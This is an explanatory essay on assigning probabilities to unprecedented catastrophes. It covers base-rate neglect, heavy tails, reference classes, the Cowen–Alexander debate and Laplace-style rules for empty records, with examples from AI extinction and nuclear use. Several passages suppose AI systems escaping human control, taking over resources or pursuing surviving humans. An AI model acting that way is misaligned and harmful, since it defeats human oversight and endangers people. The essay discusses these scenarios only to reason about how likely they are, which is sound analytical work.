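# Setting probabilities for catastrophes when evidence is thin: base rates, heavy tails and discounted mechanisms

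## Base rates, priors and tails: what has to be estimated

Risk analysts sometimes have to assign a probability to an event that has never happened, such as an all-out nuclear war, a natural disaster that ends the human species, or a loss of control over advanced AI systems. For ordinary hazards, they count past cases. To estimate the chance of a house fire next year, an insurer takes a record of similar houses and divides the number of fires by the number of houses. The result is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of comparable cases, before anyone considers the details of the present case. That class, here the similar houses, is called the reference class.

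An unprecedented catastrophe has no such count, or a count of zero. People who estimate its probability therefore tend to rely on a mechanism, a specific causal account of how it would happen. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how much weight such an account should get next to a frequency, mostly in cases where the frequency is known and anyone can compute the right answer.

### Combining a base rate with evidence

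The standard example is the taxicab problem. Two companies run the cabs in a city; 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. One night a cab hits someone and drives off, and a witness identifies it as Green. The court tests the witness in similar light and finds that the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Green?

Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, put this question and others like it mainly to applicants taking the Hebrew University's entrance exams. The median answer to the cab question was 80%, the witness's accuracy, and 36% of respondents based their answer on that accuracy alone. Only about one in ten came roughly near the correct figure of 41%.

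Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the 41%. It is easiest to use in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability held before a given piece of evidence. Here it is the base rate of Green cabs, 15%, or odds of 15 to 85. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. The witness reports Green 80% of the time when the cab is Green and 20% of the time when it is Blue, so the ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, which gives 15/85 × 4 = 60/85, or odds of 12 to 17. The posterior, the probability after accounting for the evidence, is therefore 12/(12 + 17), or about 41%.

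Counting cabs gives the same result. Of every 100 cabs, 15 are Green, and the witness would correctly call 12 of them Green. The other 85 are Blue, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of them Green. So 12 of the 29 "Green" reports are right. The testimony is good evidence and nearly triples the probability that the cab was Green, but Blue is still more likely because there are so many more Blue cabs.

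Answering 80% is base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by its details or by a vivid story while giving the base rate too little weight. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, had already found a more troubling form of it, in which the details were worthless. They told volunteers that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professionals and written a short sketch of each. They told one group of 85 people that the sample held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group of 86 that it held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five sketches and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer, with a bonus for answers close to those of an expert panel.

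The design cleverly avoids the need to know how informative a sketch is, because the sketch's likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out. The posterior odds in the two groups should therefore differ by a factor of 5.44, the ratio of their prior odds, (7/3)/(3/7). If the right answer for a sketch is 50% in the group with few engineers, it is 84% in the group with many. The volunteers' average answers were 50% and 55%, respectively.

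Kahneman and Tversky wrote one sketch to be useless as a guide to its subject's profession. It described Dick, who was 30, married, childless, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. The description's likelihood ratio is about 1, so the right answers were the base rates, 30% and 70%. The median answer was 50% in both groups. The same volunteers correctly answered 30% and 70% when they knew nothing about the man, so they could use a base rate but neglected it when given an uninformative description.

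### How general the error is

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had exaggerated how much people neglect base rates. On Koehler's reading of the literature, people almost always use base rates to some degree. They use them more when they have learned them through experience, when the problem is stated in counts, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the details of the case. Koehler also objected to judging people against Bayes' rule, because few real tasks fit it unambiguously and real-world base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable.

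Researchers disagree partly about what counts as neglect. The gap between 50% and 55% in the engineer experiment is statistically significant, so the volunteers did not ignore the base rate entirely, but the gap is much smaller than Bayes' rule requires. In a later reply, *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, Koehler (1997) agreed that what one concludes from the literature depends on the hypothesis one sets out to reject.

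The point about counts has held up, within limits. Psychologists call whole-number counts such as "12 out of 29" natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, start from a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved such problems when the numbers were given as probabilities and 24% when they were given as natural frequencies. That is a large gain, but about three quarters of people still got the problems wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many of those who failed had turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. A review by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, collects evidence that training, visual aids and skill with numbers also improve accuracy.

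A newer experiment suggests that people seize on whichever number the description makes salient, rather than consistently neglecting base rates. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) gave two sets of participants the same numbers, a base rate of 25% and evidence that is right 80% of the time, for which the correct answer is 57%. One set got the cab story, and many of their answers clustered around 80%. The other set got urns and coloured balls, and many of them answered 25%, ignoring the evidence. Very few in either set combined the two numbers. Salience fits the older results better than a fixed bias toward stories would, and it means people can underweight either the base rate or the evidence.

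Practice only partly corrects neglect of base rates, and people estimating the risk of human extinction can't practice with repeated feedback on outcomes. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave people a problem with the same numbers as Bar-Hillel's cab problem and showed them the true outcome after each of 200 rounds. More than half began by ignoring the base rate completely. The average answer fell from 64% in the first round to 54% in the last, but the correct answer was 41%. Another group, who were never told the base rate or the accuracy of the evidence and saw only the outcomes, finished closer, at 46%. Esponda and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the first group's misplaced confidence in their wrong initial answers.

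### Outcomes that come in sizes

In the cab problem, the cab is either Green or Blue, but disasters vary in size, so knowing how often wars or epidemics occur is not enough to estimate how often very large ones do. To estimate that, an analyst needs a probability distribution over sizes, and in particular its tail, the part that covers extreme outcomes.

A distribution is thin-tailed if the probability of larger outcomes falls exponentially or faster, as it does in the normal distribution, the bell curve that describes human height fairly well. It is heavy-tailed if the probability falls more slowly, as in the lognormal and Pareto distributions. Suppose that one disaster in ten, of some kind, exceeds size 10 on a scale of damage. Here are two curves that agree on this and on little else:

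| Size exceeded | Thin tail (exponential) | Heavy tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

On the thin-tailed curve, the probability falls by a factor of ten for every 10 extra units of damage, whereas on the heavy-tailed curve it only halves each time the damage doubles.

A short record does little to distinguish the thin curve from the heavy one. A record of thirty independent disasters, none above size 20, has a probability of 74% under the thin curve and 21% under the heavy curve. By Bayes' rule, this record raises the odds of the thin curve by a factor of about 3.5, which is modest evidence. Yet the two curves' probabilities for a disaster above size 100 differ by a factor of 100 million. The choice of curve can easily affect the estimate more than everything the analyst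 knows about the disasters in the record.

### When the base rate is missing

People find the cab problem hard even though it includes all the information they need: an exact base rate, a witness whose accuracy a court has tested, and only two possible cab colours. Someone estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe has none of these.

First, the base rate is missing or in dispute because the record holds no event of the right kind and analysts disagree about which other events are similar enough to use instead. *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, a response to Koehler's 1996 review, faulted it for paying too little attention to how the precision of a base rate interacts with information about the reference class, and to the possibility that a probability judgement is indeterminate. Bayes' rule still requires a prior, but that prior no longer comes from a simple count.

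People can describe mechanisms for a catastrophe, such as how a war might escalate or how an AI system might escape control, but nobody has checked how often descriptions of that quality turn out to be right. The list of mechanisms is also incomplete, so some of the probability, perhaps most of it, belongs to ways of reaching the catastrophe that nobody has described.

Two opposite mistakes are easy to make under these conditions. One is to judge by a vivid story instead of the base rate. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of Canadian students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. They asked another group for the probability that a California earthquake would cause such a flood. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable, but the geometric mean of the estimates was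 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake with the flood.

Professionals did no better at a forecasting congress in Istanbul the same year. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both the same break and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%. The added detail more than tripled the estimate, although requiring a second event cannot raise the probability.

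Under Bayes' rule, such a story should barely change the prior if a clever person could write an equally plausible one whether or not the catastrophe is on its way. Its likelihood ratio is then close to 1, as it was for the sketch of Dick. A story can still show that an outcome is possible, or point to evidence that someone could check.

The other mistake is to treat the lack of a good story as a probability of zero. Tversky and Kahneman in effect warned of this too when they wrote that scenarios make an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps seem more likely than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a five-step plan makes a good story, but if each step has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the plan succeeds 33% of the time. A machine with fifty independent ways to break down, each with a 1% chance, breaks down 39%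 of the time, even though no single one of them makes a good story.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people allow for causes they are not shown. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that fails to start, and left branches out of some versions. People were quite insensitive to the omissions. A follow-up, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), confirmed that when experimenters remove a branch, people move only part of its probability to the branch marked "all other". It attributed much of the shortfall to causes that do not come to mind. There is little reason to expect people to do better with a catastrophe no one has ever seen than with ordinary faults in a familiar machine.

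The lack of a convincing mechanism is still evidence that may lower the probability of a catastrophe. The size of the reduction depends on how likely it is that someone would have convincingly described a real catastrophe in advance. The probability falls to zero only if a catastrophe that nobody convincingly described in advance is impossible.

An estimate that avoids both mistakes starts with the reference class, which determines what to count. The analyst then examines the record, including what a run of years without a catastrophe implies about the rate. If smaller disasters of the same kind have occurred, the analyst has to choose a shape for the tail and extrapolate from them to sizes nobody has seen. The resulting number needs an allowance for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. The analyst can then revise this total when a particular mechanism gains or loses support,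 compare it with expert estimates, and decide whether it is more honest to report one number or a range.

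## Choosing a reference class

In 2015 forecasters had to judge how likely Greece was to leave the eurozone. No country had ever left, so the obvious reference class was empty. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that the event also belonged to wider classes, such as failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) quote this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but they doubt that the approach extends to human extinction.

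A forecaster can turn a list like Tetlock's into an estimate in five steps:

1. Define the event and the period precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether it happened.
2. List several classes that a critic could accept, before looking up the rate in any of them.
3. Compute the rate in each class.
4. Weigh the classes, and write down the reason for each weight.
5. Report the spread of the rates along with their average.

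Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of comparable negotiations failed, 5% of comparable agreements lost a member, and 2% of comparable currencies were forcibly replaced. A forecaster who gives these classes weights of 50%, 30% and 20% gets 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 2% = 11.9%. An honest report would be "about 12%, from classes that range from 2% to 20%". Reporting only the 12% would hide that most of it comes from the negotiations class and the forecaster's judgement about how much weight to give it.

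### Why a narrower class is not always better

The taxicab problem specified its reference class, but a real case belongs to many classes at once. A house can be a timber house, an old house and a house in a dry county, and fires occur at a different rate in each group. The probability of an event depends on how one classifies it, and the event itself doesn't determine which classification is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

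The records below, again invented, show what happens when an insurer uses every available detail to choose a reference class. The margin is the square root of the number of fires, divided by the number of houses.

| Class | Houses | Fires in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All houses | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.30% ± 0.01 |
| Timber houses | 100,000 | 500 | 0.50% ± 0.02 |
| Old timber houses with a wood stove | 2,000 | 16 | 0.80% ± 0.20 |
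| The same, on this street | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Houses identical to this one | 0 | 0 | none |

Each added detail makes the remaining houses more like the one in question but leaves fewer of them to count. The rate in the fourth row is zero, which no insurer would believe. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here is the third row. His advice doesn't settle which class to use when an insurer has good figures for timber houses and for houses with stoves, but none for houses with both.

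Philosophers long treated the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that rival views have their own versions of it, at least when they offer real guidance on what to believe. Hájek's partial remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. A house has one probability of fire given that it is timber and another given that it is timber with a stove, and there is no single true probability beyond these. Hájek concedes that the owner still has to decide which number to rely on. Treating probabilities as personal degrees of belief, or credences, doesn't help either. According to *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), the real difficulty is to say which objective considerations should constrain a credence.

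Insurers can cope with the reference class problem because they make many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across many predictions, even though they can't solve it for an individual case. Someone estimating the chance of human extinction has only one case, and starts at the bottom row of the table. To get any count at all, they have to widen the class, and each time they do, they drop a feature that might have mattered.

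### Cowen's case for agnosticism

In the spring of 2023, the bloggers Tyler Cowen, an economist, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, disagreed about what to conclude when nobody knows which wider class to use. Cowen started the debate on 27 March with *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), which the online magazine The Free Press reprinted in May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023).

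Cowen argues from the history of technology. When printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea of what would follow. Printing helped to bring about modern science and industry, and perhaps also the wars of religion, and Cowen would still take it "in a heartbeat". People can forecast the short-term effects of such changes, imperfectly, but no one is good at forecasting the long-term effects. Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely.

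Cowen's best argument is about how people come to believe in doom. Destroying is easier than creating, and also easier to describe. Someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will easily see how everything could end but struggle to see how it could keep working, and their conclusions will get gloomier the longer they argue. If Cowen is right, stories of doom are about as uninformative as the sketch of Dick, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

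*My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023) gives a more careful version. Sempere worries that selection effects shape which arguments people discover and pass on, and that uncertainty accumulates over long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts. He directs these worries at very high estimates, such as 80% by 2070, and still considers the risk important.

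Cowen also makes a practical argument. When critics ask whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land, he answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He supports work on making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. These points bear on what to do about AI but give no reason to think extinction less probable, so someone could accept them and still think it quite likely.

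In the conversation introduced by *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen says that people worried about AI risk bear the burden of proof and need to make a more convincing case, but he gives no number.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, summarized the argument as "nobody has any idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine." He was unsure what the strongest version would be, so he tried several.

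Perhaps Cowen means that very few things threaten to kill all of humanity, so the base rate is very low and only a strong argument could justify a higher probability. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. There is no base rate for that, but it would be odd to conclude that the ship is harmless. One can always find something resembling a base rate. People have made about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture and none has killed humanity, which suggests a rate near 0%. Alexander counters that about a dozen times in human evolution a more intelligent species arose from an earlier one and wiped it out, which suggests a rate near 100%. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis". Alexander's point is that Cowen needs an argument for choosing one class over another and hasn't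 given one.

Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, so its chance is 1%. The starship's crew might likewise be scientists, missionaries, traders or long dead. By this reasoning, thinking of another hundred harmless explanations would halve the danger. The mistake is to treat extinction as a single scenario and survival as many. Both could happen in an enormous number of ways. Each way is improbable when fully described, but that doesn't show whether extinction or survival is more likely.

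Alexander also considers the view that a scenario nobody can prove has a probability of zero. He recalls doctors who reassured people that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between humans, before anyone had studied the question. Without evidence, he says, we usually have to fall back on base rates. For example, an untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, because most things don't cure cancer.

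Alexander's objections do not refute Cowen's point about stories of doom. But an analyst who discounts those stories is left with the prior, and still has to decide what it is. Cowen's post offers only one possible reason for a low prior, the record of earlier technologies, and that reference class needs a defence like any other.

### Whether total uncertainty means 50%

Alexander ends with a rule. Someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%; his example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a question made of invented words. Anyone who gives a different number must be drawing on some information, and should say what it is. (His own estimate for AI causing human extinction is 33%.)

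The rule applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to the possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works fairly well for bloxors because the reader has no idea whether "greeblic" means "large" or "not large". Swapping the two meanings would change nothing the reader knows, so the probability should be the same either way, and only 50% meets that condition.

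"Will AI cause human extinction?" uses words that people understand, so it has no such symmetry, and if each outcome gets an equal probability, the answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Extinction gets 1/2 if the outcomes are extinction and survival, but 1/3 if survival is split into survival under the control of AI systems and survival under human control. The rule also gives inconsistent answers for different dates. If extinction by 2050 and extinction by 2100 each get 50%, extinction between those years gets 0%, but the same rule should give it 50% because it is also a yes-or-no question.

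Philosophers call this the partition problem, and it affects rates as well as outcomes. Suppose an analyst knows only that the annual probability of some catastrophe lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10. The analyst could represent this ignorance by spreading belief evenly over that range, which gives a 90% chance that the annual risk exceeds 1% and an average risk of 5%. The analyst could equally spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" is as likely as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10". The chance that the annual risk exceeds 1% is then only 20%, and the average risk is 0.9%.

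As *On Having No Clue* observes, it is circular to defend the principle of indifference by saying that some ways of dividing up the possibilities are more reasonable than others. The principle was supposed to justify equal probabilities, but the only reason to prefer a particular division is a prior belief that its parts are about equally probable.

Alexander's 50% and the 1% he mocks therefore both come from treating every possibility as equally likely, with two possibilities in the first case and a hundred in the second. His complaint that the 1% falsely assumes equally likely scenarios also applies to the 50%. He is right that any number needs an argument to support it, including 50%.

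xepo, a commenter on LessWrong, raises a different objection: people act differently towards a fair coin and towards a question they know nothing about, although both get 50%. The difference becomes clear when evidence arrives. Ten heads in a row from a coin known to be fair leave the next flip at 50%, whereas anyone who had met ten greeblic bloxors would expect the next one to be greeblic. So 50% may be a reasonable first answer about bloxors, but it ought to move quickly.

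### Freitas-Groff's estimates for AI

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, set out to collect the plausible classes for AI instead of defending one. The event is human extinction caused by superhuman AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that exceeds human ability, and the period runs to 2070. These are his fifty-year figures for the five classes that bear on extinction:

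| Class | What Freitas-Groff counts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species they drive extinct | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions per invention that might have looked lethal | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | Harm in reported incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.14% |
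| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovas, biological attacks and others | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

He weights estimates equally by default, reduces the weight of near-duplicates, and adjusts the weights further when he finds the case for a class especially strong or weak. He gives the most weight to newly capable species, partly because most arguments about AI risk are really about intelligence and should apply to clever animals too. Known extinction threats come next, and he gives the other classes far less weight. He has little faith in the incident data because none of the distributions he tried fits them.

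The resulting priors run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The arithmetic mean across the classes is 3.75%, while the geometric mean is 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower. For example, two equally weighted classes with rates of 10% and 0.001% have an arithmetic mean of about 5% and a geometric mean (the square root of their product) of 0.1%. If the weights express how likely each class is to be the right guide, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean, because a 50% chance of facing a 10% risk is already a 5% risk. In that case 3.75% is the better summary, but it depends heavily on whether the classes with high rates deserve their weight.

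The class with the most weight is also the least stable, because its rate depends on which species are counted, even when the evidence is the same. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only newly capable species in the class. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other great apes, so including all eight great ape species lowers the average to 6.25%. Including all 450 or so primate species lowers it to 0.11%. Alexander's dozen successor species aren't counted, because Freitas-Groff excludes cases in which one species simply evolved into another.

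The estimate for threatening inventions is just as sensitive. None of them has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on a starting assumption and on how many inventions people would once have found frightening. A count of about 80 gives 0.6%, and a count of 9 gives 5%. Freitas-Groff expects these figures to be too high because they leave out everything else people know about human survival.

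The definition of the event matters at least as much as the choice of reference class. When Freitas-Groff asks what share of humanity's resources AI systems would come to control, and adds governments and corporations as another reference class, the range becomes 5% to 60%. An estimate of "AI catastrophe" could vary widely if it doesn't distinguish extinction from loss of control.

Freitas-Groff finds the complaint about reference class tennis informative but not very damaging. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them all shows which one a person must rely on to reach a given number. The exercise readily supports estimates in single-digit or low double-digit percentages, and he says only the effect of humans on megafauna gives a much higher one. He offers the results as a starting point, and in a comment on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and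 Takeover* he puts his own final probabilities above these priors.

### Whether any class is good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of reference classes to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. They rank forecasts by how closely the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. The resemblance is closest for coin tosses. For car accidents, the choice of past data might change an estimate by about 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. The resemblance is weaker for geopolitical events such as a Greek exit, and far weaker still for human extinction from AI. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

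A serious objection to the species class is that people will presumably design the AI systems in question, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans. Freitas-Groff mentions this difference as a reason the class might give too high a rate, but offers no figure to correct for it.

The best reply is that knowledge of causes can substitute for frequencies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the risk from asteroids, although nobody has recorded an impact that ended a civilisation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They can model how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, and estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. They know from physics which features of small impacts carry over to large ones. *The propensity theory* (2007) defends a general version of this idea, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causality to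 solve the reference class problem for single cases. An analyst with a reliable causal model can ignore most details of a case and match only those that affect the outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that asteroids are a purely physical system, whereas the risk from AI depends on technological progress and governance. Researchers have tried to estimate how much computation an AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain. These estimates rest on much shakier assumptions than those about asteroids, and even a correct estimate wouldn't tell us whether people would lose control of the AGI.

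They are right that nobody has a causal model of AI catastrophe nearly that good, but a partial understanding of causes can still improve the choice of class. Freitas-Groff reports that the sudden arrival of humans in Australia and the Americas apparently killed off 62–80% of the megafauna there, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. If the suddenness explains the difference, someone who expects AI to advance abruptly has a reason to use the higher figures. An AI system with its own goals might also pursue survivors, which an asteroid doesn't do, so the rates for natural threats are probably too low for AI.

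Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". That is a reason against discarding the numbers altogether. A class that only loosely resembles the case still supports a wide range of probabilities, such as Freitas-Groff's, and that range excludes some answers. Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is whether a government should act on so wide a range, which is a separate question.

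### How a bad choice shows itself

Some reference classes are bad because their definition already contains the answer. If "predecessor" means a species that a later one replaced, then every predecessor was replaced, and the rate of 100% carries no information. Many of the replaced species may also have changed gradually into their successors rather than being wiped out.

Other classes contain members that could never have caused the event. "Major inventions" includes ploughs and printing presses, but no plough could have killed everyone. One way to test a class is to apply it to an extreme case. Based on the hundred harmless inventions, the estimated risk would be the same for a new kind of plough as for a bomb built to destroy all life, so the class must be too broad to reflect what makes an invention dangerous.

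An analyst can also test a reference class on past questions with known answers. Before the British referendum of 2016, no member state had left the European Union. A forecaster who counted only departures from the Union would have put the chance of a departure near zero. Including withdrawals from other international agreements would have given the forecaster a nonzero base rate to start from.

It is also a warning sign when a small change in the definition shifts the rate a lot, like the drop from 50% to 0.11% for megafauna, though this doesn't show which definition is wrong. Analysts should give their reason for drawing the boundary where they do or, if they have none, report both figures.

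The hardest fault to detect is choosing a reference class because of the rate it gives, since a person who has seen the rate can find respectable reasons for almost any class. Analysts should therefore list the classes before calculating the rates. An analyst who has already seen the rates can still ask whether they would have kept a class if its rate had supported the opposite conclusion.

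## Reading a record that contains no catastrophe

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. An analyst who divides the number of events by the 81 years since then gets an annual probability of zero. The same calculation would have given zero after three years, when nobody had grounds for such confidence. To get a usable number, the analyst has to combine the record with a prior belief about the rate. Counting the years since 1945 also involves choosing a reference class, because it treats each year as another trial of the same kind.

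### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His method works equally well for events that have never happened. Suppose each trial has the same unknown chance p of producing the event. Laplace began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the chance is p, a run of n trials without the event has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of p by that amount. The probability of an event on the next trial is the average of p under the new weights. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, it is

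∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

For nuclear weapons, n is 81 years without use, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of use next year at 1/83, or 1.2%. The rule amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the real ones, one with the event and one without. Forecasters call these a virtual success and a virtual failure, where "success" means that the event occurs, even if it is harmful.

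The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, with density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). It puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, which suits the idea that many events either almost always happen or almost never do. Using it is equivalent to adding half a virtual success and half a virtual failure to the record, so the estimate becomes 0.5/(n + 1). For nuclear weapons that is 0.5/82, or 0.6%.

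When a record contains no events, Laplace's estimate stays about twice Jeffreys' however long the record grows. The whole numerator then comes from the prior, which adds one to the event count in Laplace's estimate and a half in Jeffreys'. That difference would hardly matter if the record held twenty events. The length of an empty record therefore determines the estimate only to within a factor of about two, and more quiet years will not show which of the two is right.

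### The rule of three

Drug safety researchers have the same problem when a trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. They often report an upper limit on its frequency instead of an estimate. The limit is the rate p at which a trial of n patients would have only a 5% chance of finding no cases, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, p is close to 3/n. If none of 1,500 patients has the side effect, the 95% upper limit is 1 in 500. For 81 years without nuclear use, the limit is about 3.7% a year.

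*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule of three for samples above 30, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect, in how many patients and for how long. How thoroughly anyone looked also matters for less visible events, such as accidents that governments keep secret, though not for a nuclear attack, which nobody could overlook. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule can also make side effects that nobody observed look more common than they are. The limit depends only on the sample size, so a trial of 30 patients allows a frequency of up to 10% for any side effect it didn't find, even one that the treatment never causes.

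The 3.7% for nuclear weapons is also an upper limit, not a best guess. At that annual rate, the world would have about a 2% chance of getting through the next century without nuclear use. An annual rate of 1 in 10,000 would fit the same 81 years well and make nuclear use in the next century very unlikely.

### From one year to a century

To get from one year to a hundred, it is tempting to take Laplace's 1/83 and multiply it out. The chance of a hundred quiet years would be (82/83)¹⁰⁰, or 30%, which leaves a 70% chance of nuclear use. But this calculation holds the rate at 1/83 for the whole century, as if the analyst would learn nothing from decades of further peace. Laplace's rule lowers the estimate after every quiet year. The chance of a hundred quiet years is then

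82/83 × 83/84 × … × 181/182 = 82/182 = 45%

because every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of nuclear use within the century is 55%. The same procedure with the Jeffreys prior gives 33%.

| Prior | Next year | Next century, rate unknown | Next century, rate fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.2% | 55% | 70% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 33% | 46% |

The figures in the third column are predictive probabilities, meaning the chance of an event averaged over the possible values of the rate. To see why they are lower, suppose the true annual rate is either 0.1% or 2.3%, with equal probability. The average rate is 1.2%, which compounds to a 70% chance of an event within a century. But the low rate gives 10% and the high rate gives 90%, so the correct answer is 50%. Using the average rate overstates the risk because raising the rate adds little to the probability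 of an event that is already nearly certain. After fifty years without an event, an analyst would be about 75% sure that the lower rate is the true one, and would put the chance of an event in the following year at 0.6% instead of 1.2%.

If the annual rate of catastrophe is constant but uncertain, averaging the probability of a catastrophe in the next century over the possible rates never gives a higher figure than compounding the mean rate over 100 years. The gap is small if the record is much longer than the forecast period. After 10,000 years without a catastrophe, both methods give about a 1% chance of one in the next century.

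### When the unit of trial matters

Applying Laplace's rule to a period of time requires choosing how long a trial lasts, and the choice affects the result. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because they started from different priors. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a 50% chance and the second gave it 1 in 11.

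The standard repair is to model the event as arriving at random at an unknown rate of λ per year. The chance of no event in T years is then e^(−λT), and the number of events follows a Poisson distribution. The prior for λ is a gamma distribution, a flexible family with two settings, a and b, which behave like a number of virtual events and a number of virtual years. Updating is then just addition: after S events in T years, the settings become a + S and b + T. Averaging over λ, the chance of no event in the next t years is

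[(b + T)/(b + T + t)]^(a + S)

This is Gamma–Poisson updating. For nuclear weapons, S is 0 and T is 81. With one virtual event and no virtual years, the chance of a quiet century is 81/181, or 45%, which matches Laplace. With half a virtual event, the chance is the square root of 81/181, or 67%, which matches Jeffreys.

One could also start with no virtual events. Sevilla and Erdil favour that prior in principle because it is the only one that stays the same whether time is measured in days or decades. But when the record contains no events, it gives a 100% chance that the event will never happen. They call this result absurd, so they add one virtual event. They warn that this makes the estimated probability too high when the record is still short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

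For the nuclear record, Laplace's rule gives 55% for the next century whether the analyst counts months or years, and 53% if the analyst counts eight decades as eight trials. The unit matters when a single trial takes up much of the record, as with the earthquakes, or when trials will come faster or slower than before. Suppose the danger comes from international crises, and that 20 have occurred in 81 years (an invented number). At the same pace, about 25 will occur in the next century, and Laplace's rule gives a 54% chance that at least one leads to nuclear use. If there are 40 crises instead, the chance is 66%.

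Sevilla and Erdil argue that if an analyst deliberately starts a record at an event, the event was bound to be there, so it shows that such a thing is possible but gives no other information about the rate. This applies to a nuclear record that begins with the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The record could also start in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and a nuclear war between two armed sides became possible. That leaves 77 years and raises Laplace's annual figure only to 1.3%.

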